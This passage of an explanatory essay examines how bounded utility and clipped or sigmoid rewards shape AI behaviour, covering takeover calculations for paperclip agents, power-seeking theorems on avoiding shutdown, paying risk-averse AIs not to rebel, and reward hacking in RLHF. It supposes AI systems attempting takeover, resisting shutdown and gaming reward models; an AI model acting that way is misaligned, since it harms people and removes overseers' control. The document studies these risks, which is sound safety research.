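This gives a reason to expect an agent with a cut-off to be less dangerous than an unbounded one. An unbounded agent would attempt a takeover of the world with a 1% chance of success, because it values the possible paperclips so highly. An agent with a cut-off might already be 99.9999999% likely to reach its goal. If its best takeover plan were 99.9% likely to work, the plan would introduce a 0.001 chance of failure to remove a doubt of at most 10⁻⁹, so it would lose about a million times as much as it could gain.

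A more capable agent might have a takeover plan that is less likely to fail, but it might also be better at checking its paperclips, which would leave it with less doubt to remove. Greater capability therefore makes takeover more attractive only if the risk of the takeover plan falls below the doubt that would remain under the modest plan. The argument doesn't establish which will fall faster. Opposition matters too. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make very modest demands instead of attempting a takeover, since people would be more likely to grant them and less likely to defeat it. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a cut-off.

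Comparing the two plans as alternatives may make the agent look safer than it is, however. It could make its nine paperclips first and attempt a takeover afterwards, purely as insurance. Let k be the probability that a failed attempt costs it the paperclips, for instance because people confiscate them. If a successful takeover guarantees nine paperclips, the agent attempts it when

q/(1 − q) > k(1 − r)/r

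The table shows the chance of success that the takeover needs.

| Chance that failure costs the paperclips | Residual doubt of 1 in 1,000 | Residual doubt of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 0 | any above 0 | any above 0 |

An agent with a cut-off will try even a hopeless plan if it risks no paperclips by trying. So the protection depends on the agent having something to lose, and people might deter it by making sure that it would lose its paperclips if it failed. The saturating agents need much stronger deterrence. With a residual doubt of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing nine paperclips, the exponential agent attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above about 1.7%, and the hyperbolic agent does so above about 1%.

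A penalty for effort helps here as well. An agent with the cut-off min(x, 9) can gain at most 9r from removing all its doubt. If r is one in a billion, no plan with a penalty above nine billionths of a unit is worthwhile. The hyperbolic agent with nine paperclips could still gain about 4.5 units from a takeover, so only a very large penalty would discourage it. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, because building one small machine that copies itself may take the agent little effort. Another commenter on Armstrong's post warned that such a machine could be extremely dangerous without being a maximiser.

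### Keeping options open

These calculations assume that the designer has given the agent the intended goal. A different argument starts from the possibility that the goal might be almost anything. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli prove that many ways of making decisions tend to favour power, which includes staying switched on and keeping options open. Their result covers maximisers, satisficers and agents that choose partly at random.

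For example, a program might be able to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The four outcomes have utilities of 12, 9, 3 and 0, which can be assigned to them in 24 ways. A satisficer that accepts any utility of at least 10 needs the outcome worth 12. To get it, the satisficer has to stay on in 18 of the assignments and let people switch it off in the other 6.

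Lowering the level to 9 doesn't make the program more willing to be switched off. Two outcomes are now good enough, and the satisficer picks one of them at random. In half the assignments it is certain to stay on, and in the other half it has an even chance, so being switched off is never the more likely choice. A maximiser whose utility function cuts off at 9 behaves the same way if it breaks ties at random.

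The general result relies on what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, which roughly means that changing which outcomes have high utility changes which outcomes the agent brings about. Suppose staying on gives the agent access to n sets of outcomes, each of which could take the place of the outcomes available when it is off. If the agent is retargetable in the required way, then among the ways of reassigning any given utility function's values to outcomes, at least n times as many favour staying on as favour being switched off.

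The result counts all these reassignments equally, but a designer doesn't choose among them at random. The designer could give a high utility to the outcome where the program has made nine paperclips and people have switched it off. With min(x, 9), the program is indifferent to being switched off after making nine paperclips, unless it still has some doubt that it made them. The satisficer version of the result also assumes that the agent chooses at random among acceptable options. A tie-breaking rule that favoured being switched off could produce different behaviour.

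The case for existential risk requires that agents with many different goals seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind fail to establish this. In the example, the program only avoids being switched off, which is far short of taking over the world. The theorem is better evidence that a cut-off won't make an agent accept shutdown than that an agent with a cut-off will attempt a takeover.

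### Paying an AI not to gamble

Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs for cooperating is meant to make the modest plan more reliable than the drastic one. If a failed rebellion would leave the AI with nothing, a large enough payment can secure its cooperation whenever it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. This is the earlier comparison between q and 1 − r.

The payments can be small. At a 10% annual discount rate, the $394 in Forethought's main example is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, this is around 0.1% of what companies charge for their best models. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly because developers might misjudge how cautious the AI is. It also recommends paying every running copy separately, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the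 others.

Developers could also pay an AI for work that would make rebellion harder. Suppose a safety task would lower an AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the risk-averse AI in the main example would accept $1.99. Risk aversion also makes it harder for outsiders to buy the AI's help. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay what they promise, it refuses the outsider even if offered the whole universe.

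Forethought accepts that none of this works for an AI that is almost certain it could take over. Its answer is that less powerful AIs will exist first, and that even a powerful AI passes through earlier stages of training when it is less sure of success. Such an AI has to consider that an apparent opportunity may be a test, or that its developers may be watching. Developers could use this period to make deals with the AI and learn whether it is misaligned. They would have to make those deals before the AI becomes more confident of taking over than of being paid.

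When Forethought presented the idea in its newsletter, a reader worried that the idea would remove "warning shots", because an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in return for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage. A critic in a separate discussion with Forethought thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a laboratory deal. The critic also doubted companies would get much useful work from these AIs, because the companies would probably retrain an obviously misaligned model until it stopped accepting deals.

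Risk aversion might also make an AI less useful. An AI that runs a large company has to take some risks with the company's money, and one that negotiates a slowdown in AI development may need to take risks to gain influence. Forethought replies that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AIs. This answer works better for an AI that works for pay than for one that cares directly about the company's success.

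Payment also makes an AI with the exponential function less likely to refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe, since it could use the money to reduce the damage. Forethought estimates that if the AI is more than 50% sure it could receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that doubles the risk. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to obey one that raises the risk a thousandfold.

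### Can training make a model this cautious?

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by making Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low. They compared training on worked answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. According to Forethought, the resulting caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

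Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a "constitution" that described the model as risk-averse about its own resources and gave it the exponential function with a ceiling equivalent to $100. One copy of the model, the teacher, had this text in its instructions. The researchers trained a second copy to respond similarly without the text, using 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. They used menus of options with numerical probabilities only in the test.

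One test question tells the model that it has $70,000 and offers two gambles:

- The cautious gamble gains $28,000 with probability 0.86 and loses $70,000 with probability 0.14.
- The ambitious gamble gains $890,000 with probability 0.78 and loses $70,000 with probability 0.22.

The expected gains are $14,280 and $678,800, so a risk-neutral agent takes the ambitious gamble. The exponential agent takes the cautious one because it is less likely to lose everything that way. But we can't tell from this question which bounded function a model has learned. If utility depends on the model's final wealth and has a ceiling of $100, all three functions favour the cautious gamble, by about 86 to 78.

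Smaller gambles can distinguish these utility functions. With the same ceiling, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth as much as a guaranteed $50 under the cut-off function, about $38 under the exponential and about $33 under the hyperbolic. Dhoot and colleagues included questions on which an exponential agent would be nearly indifferent, and their trained version of Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every one. They didn't test whether their method could teach a model other kinds of risk aversion, such as hyperbolic.

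The researchers trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard menus, the Gemma models became almost as cautious as their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. The results were different when the format changed, for example when the decision was part of a larger piece of work or when words such as "likely" replaced probabilities. In these tests, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over four kinds of question, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the benchmark. For the Gemma models, benchmark training did as well as the constitution or better.

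When the researchers removed the menu and asked how to allocate a budget, models that had learned from the benchmark often put all of it on the gamble. Part of what they learned seems to be how to answer a certain kind of question. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to influence a choice as unfamiliar as whether to rebel. The constitution gives some protection against it, but inconsistently. These tests also involved hypothetical choices.

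As a side effect, training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Their general abilities barely changed, and their willingness to seek power changed only slightly.

The constitution gives the model conflicting instructions about tiny risks. The model should never give up a plainly good bet just to avoid a tiny chance of loss, but it should also follow the exponential function. Suppose it must choose between $1,000 for certain and a 99.99% chance of $10,000. The second option looks like a plainly good bet, but $1,000 already gives the model about 99.995% of its highest possible utility. If it follows the function, it will therefore take the $1,000, giving up the chance of another $9,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of getting nothing.

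## Clipped and squashed rewards in trained systems

Machine-learning researchers have trained programs with functions of both shapes, but as rewards instead of utilities. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded actions become more common. Developers often clip rewards, replacing any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself, which makes a cut-off, usually at both ends. Another option is to pass the reward through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which rises from near 0 and levels off towards 1.

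Clipping each reward does not limit the total. If a program gets a reward of 1 for every paperclip, a thousand paperclips still bring a total of 1,000 when each reward is clipped at 1. Many algorithms discount later rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, rewards of at most 1 never add up to more than 100. But this limit comes from counting later rewards less, not from giving less weight to large amounts. A language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, so its average reward is closer to an expected utility.

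A trained program also may not be a maximiser. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the program may have learned habits that earned reward without representing the reward or using it to choose actions. Its behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence of how an agent that maximises min(x, c) or a saturating function would behave.

### Atari games

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues described DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings. Scores vary enormously between games, so the team clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examines how this changed the program's objective. Clipping is harmless in Pong, where no reward lies outside the range. But in Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, and both count as 1 after clipping, so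 training favours frequent rewards over large ones.

The limit is so low that nearly every reward reaches it. Given a choice between a certain 25-point pellet and a 90% chance of a 1,600-point ghost, an agent maximising expected clipped reward would choose the pellet (1 against 0.9), while an agent maximising expected score would choose the ghost (1,440 against 25).

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that continually rescales the numbers the program learns to predict, and compared the two on 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the program trained with clipped rewards got no more for eating a ghost than a pellet, while the unclipped program learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the unclipped program went straight for the mothership, which gave many points and led to the next level, but the clipped program shot at anything that moved and scored more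 in the long run. The unclipped program did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games.

Clipping was used to make learning stable, not to make the program cautious. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of learning updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single setting suited them all. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a similar result for single programs trained on all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the median score was 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it.

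Clipping also happened to suit many Atari games, where, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, collecting many rewards, whatever their size, is a good strategy. The programs' success with clipped rewards therefore doesn't show that a low ceiling would work where a few large outcomes matter most.

### Why extreme scores matter for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The scores contain errors, and a language model can exploit these errors to get high scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,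 which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed from those of the original model.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, there is then a policy (a way of choosing answers) whose average score is above the target and whose KL divergence is below the limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the scores, the answers may be no better than before.

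The policy works by giving a tiny probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose nearly all of a model's answers score 0, but with probability 1/t³ it gives a nonsensical answer that scores t, where t can be a thousand, a million, a billion and so on. Training then raises the probability of one of these nonsensical answers to 10/t. The last column caps every score at 10.

| Extreme score | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Average score | Average with a ceiling of 10 |
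|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 10 | 0.0000001 |

As the answers get more extreme, the average score stays at 10 and the divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the model gives its usual answers all but one time in a hundred million, so the real quality of its answers hasn't improved. If the probability were 1,000/t instead, the average would be 1,000 and the divergence would still shrink to zero.

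With a ceiling, a probability p of an extreme answer adds at most p times the ceiling, as with any unlikely outcome. The cut-off, exponential and hyperbolic functions all give almost exactly the values in the last column. If the penalty equals the KL divergence, it outweighs the gain in every row.

A reward ceiling keeps extreme answers rare only if it is low compared with the strength of the KL penalty. If β is the coefficient on the KL divergence, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a ceiling of 10 and β = 1, no answer becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely, so an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁹ stays below 1 in 40,000. With β = 0.1, the factor can reach e¹⁰⁰, and the ideal policy gives the extreme answers almost every time.

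The ceiling also has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that a bounded function of the *average* score doesn't prevent the failure. For example, min(E[score], 9) is at its maximum of 9 in every row of the table, so the policy can gain only by lowering the penalty, which it does by moving to rarer and more extreme answers. The same weakness lets a satisficer accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips.

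It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. Training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and in a run of 33,000 answers, one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of appearing even once. Ordinary reward hacking can still occur without heavy tails, because the errors in a score may be linked to real faults in the answers.

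A ceiling on reward causes a new problem when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, training won't teach the program to take huge gains or losses into account.

Developers could change the penalty instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in tiny probabilities more heavily. The version with α = 2 gives 11.5, 18.4 and 25.3 for the three rows of the table, so the penalty rises as the answers become more extreme.

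### What each shape rewards above the limit

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtracted a reference score from each answer's score, a step called centring, and used the logarithm of the sigmoid of the result as the reward. This reward has no floor. It is nearly linear in the score well below the reference and approaches a ceiling of 0 above it. For helpfulness, they set the reference at a score that about 15% of the original model's answers would exceed.

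The table compares the slopes of three functions, meaning how much reward each adds per extra unit of score.

| Score relative to the reference | Clip at 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The slope is zero above the clip, while the sigmoid and log-sigmoid still have a small positive slope at high scores. The training algorithm responds to differences in reward between answers. If all the answers it samples score above the clip, they earn the same reward, and only the penalty still affects training, pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. With a sigmoid or log-sigmoid, the highest-scoring answer still earns slightly more, so training still pushes weakly towards higher scores.

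Wang and colleagues compare two answers that the reward model prefers to the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. Clipping the score at 5 would give a factor of about 1.5, and clipping it at 4 would give exactly 1 because both scores are above 4.

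The plain sigmoid has a drawback below the reference, where it curves upwards and so, like a step function, favours long shots. Suppose a model can give an answer that scores −3 for certain, or one with a 10% chance of scoring 3 and a 90% chance of scoring −10. Under the sigmoid, the safe answer has a reward of 0.047 and the risky one an expected reward of 0.095. The log-sigmoid and the clip are concave, so both favour the safe answer by a wide margin.

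Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless. At every level of KL divergence, the transformed reward produced more wins against the original model than the raw score did. It also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional. Neither centring nor the log-sigmoid helped on its own. With a fixed reference, the reward may saturate too early on some prompts and stay almost linear on others.

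A ceiling also helps when a model has to satisfy several goals, because a very high score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same probability on harmlessness, while the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, but adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead makes the first answer about 1.8 times as likely relative to the second.

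### Clipping and sigmoids in the same experiment

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several reward functions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference answer, written by the original model, from the new answer's score and takes the sigmoid of the difference. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer.

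Another language model judged the trained model's answers after one pass of training through the data. The win rate, adjusted for length, compares the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench is a test scored from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clip around the running average | 0% | 1.26 |
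| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The sigmoid did best and the clip did worst, but this isn't a fair comparison of saturating and cut-off rewards. The clip kept scores within one standard deviation of their running average, so its upper limit could rise with the model's scores. A model could therefore keep increasing its reward by raising its scores, which a fixed limit would prevent.

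Fu and colleagues tested fixed ceilings, including min(r, 5), and found that a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking. They left these ceilings out of the benchmark comparison, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen one would match the sigmoid. The rescaled reward is linear but did nearly as well as the sigmoid, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping rewards small. In a second pass through the data, however, the rescaled reward's win rate fell while the sigmoid's stayed high.

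A ceiling alone did not always prevent reward hacking. One bounded function that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly still led to it later in training. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8 and became less reliable beyond that. On the sigmoid, 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. A developer could use such a measurement to decide where a reward should level off.

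The sigmoid also still strongly favors higher scores where its curve looks almost flat. In the main experiment, the KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.005. At that strength, the ideal policy would raise the probability of an answer scoring 6 above the reference, relative to one scoring 3 above it, about 8,000-fold. A clip at 3 would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. The sigmoid may therefore delay reward hacking in a run of limited length without removing the incentive for it.

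Part of the benefit seems to be numerical, as it was in Atari. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm with no critic, the sigmoid helped less. With Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the raw score and ended near 62% under the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% to 81%.

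GRPO may also undo some of the saturation from a sigmoid, but it can't recover differences that a clip has removed. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides each reward's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five answers score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.993 and 1, but after the division the lowest becomes about −1.9 and the highest about 0.8, compared with −1.4 and 1.4 for the raw scores. A clip at 5 gives all five answers the same reward, so they all get 0.

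Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a later experiment and gave the sigmoid-trained model win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the language model acting as judge. But the sigmoid mainly kept a good model from getting worse. Fu and colleagues found little improvement in the best version of each model during training.

### Results from 2026

The indifference that a plateau causes also appears in trained models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping the reward r at B reduced reward hacking but gave excellent and acceptable answers the same reward. This lowered the quality of the results, sometimes below that of an unmodified baseline. The preprint's threshold-based reward did better, but the comparison didn't include a sigmoid with the same ceiling.

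Saturating functions can have the same problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a preprint on scoring answers against lists of criteria, describes a common method that scores each criterion by a judge's probability that the answer meets it. When the judge is confident, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the scoring is almost yes-or-no.

Making an abrupt limit random softens it. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) does this for a model that earns 1 for a correct solution within a length limit and 0 for a longer one. Drawing the limit at random from a range makes the expected reward fall gradually as length increases, and a bell-shaped distribution of limits makes it follow a sigmoid. This is a working example of averaging over uncertain cut-offs, although here the cut-off applies to the length of an answer, and longer answers earn less.

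Floors have had less attention. *LongR* (2026) tested one on a reward that could not exceed 1 but could fall without limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall score on a test of long documents from 36.23 to 36.98, a small gain in a single comparison.

### Sure payoffs and long shots

These experiments measure game scores, answer quality and the amount of reward hacking. None of them tests whether a system trained on a clipped reward and one trained on a saturating reward choose differently between a sure payoff and a long shot.

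Other researchers do give language models gambles, but without varying the reward function. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models how much they would pay for a gamble with prizes of $100, $50 and nothing, or which of two such gambles they prefer. Dhoot and colleagues come closer by teaching their models caution, but they used a written constitution instead of a clipped or saturating reward. On separate questions about attitudes to risk, the constitution changed the models' answers far more than training on demonstrations did.

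A direct test would train two copies of a program on the same gambles, one with min(x, 10) as its reward and the other with the exponential function with a ceiling of 10. The researchers could then offer each copy a choice between ten paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of a thousand. Under the cut-off, the certain ten has the higher expected reward (10 against 9), while under the exponential function the gamble does (9 against 6.3). Such training could include gambles with a 1 in 1,000 chance, which the program would win about ten times in 10,000 rounds. It would never win one with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, so its choice there would depend on how it generalised from the gambles it had seen.
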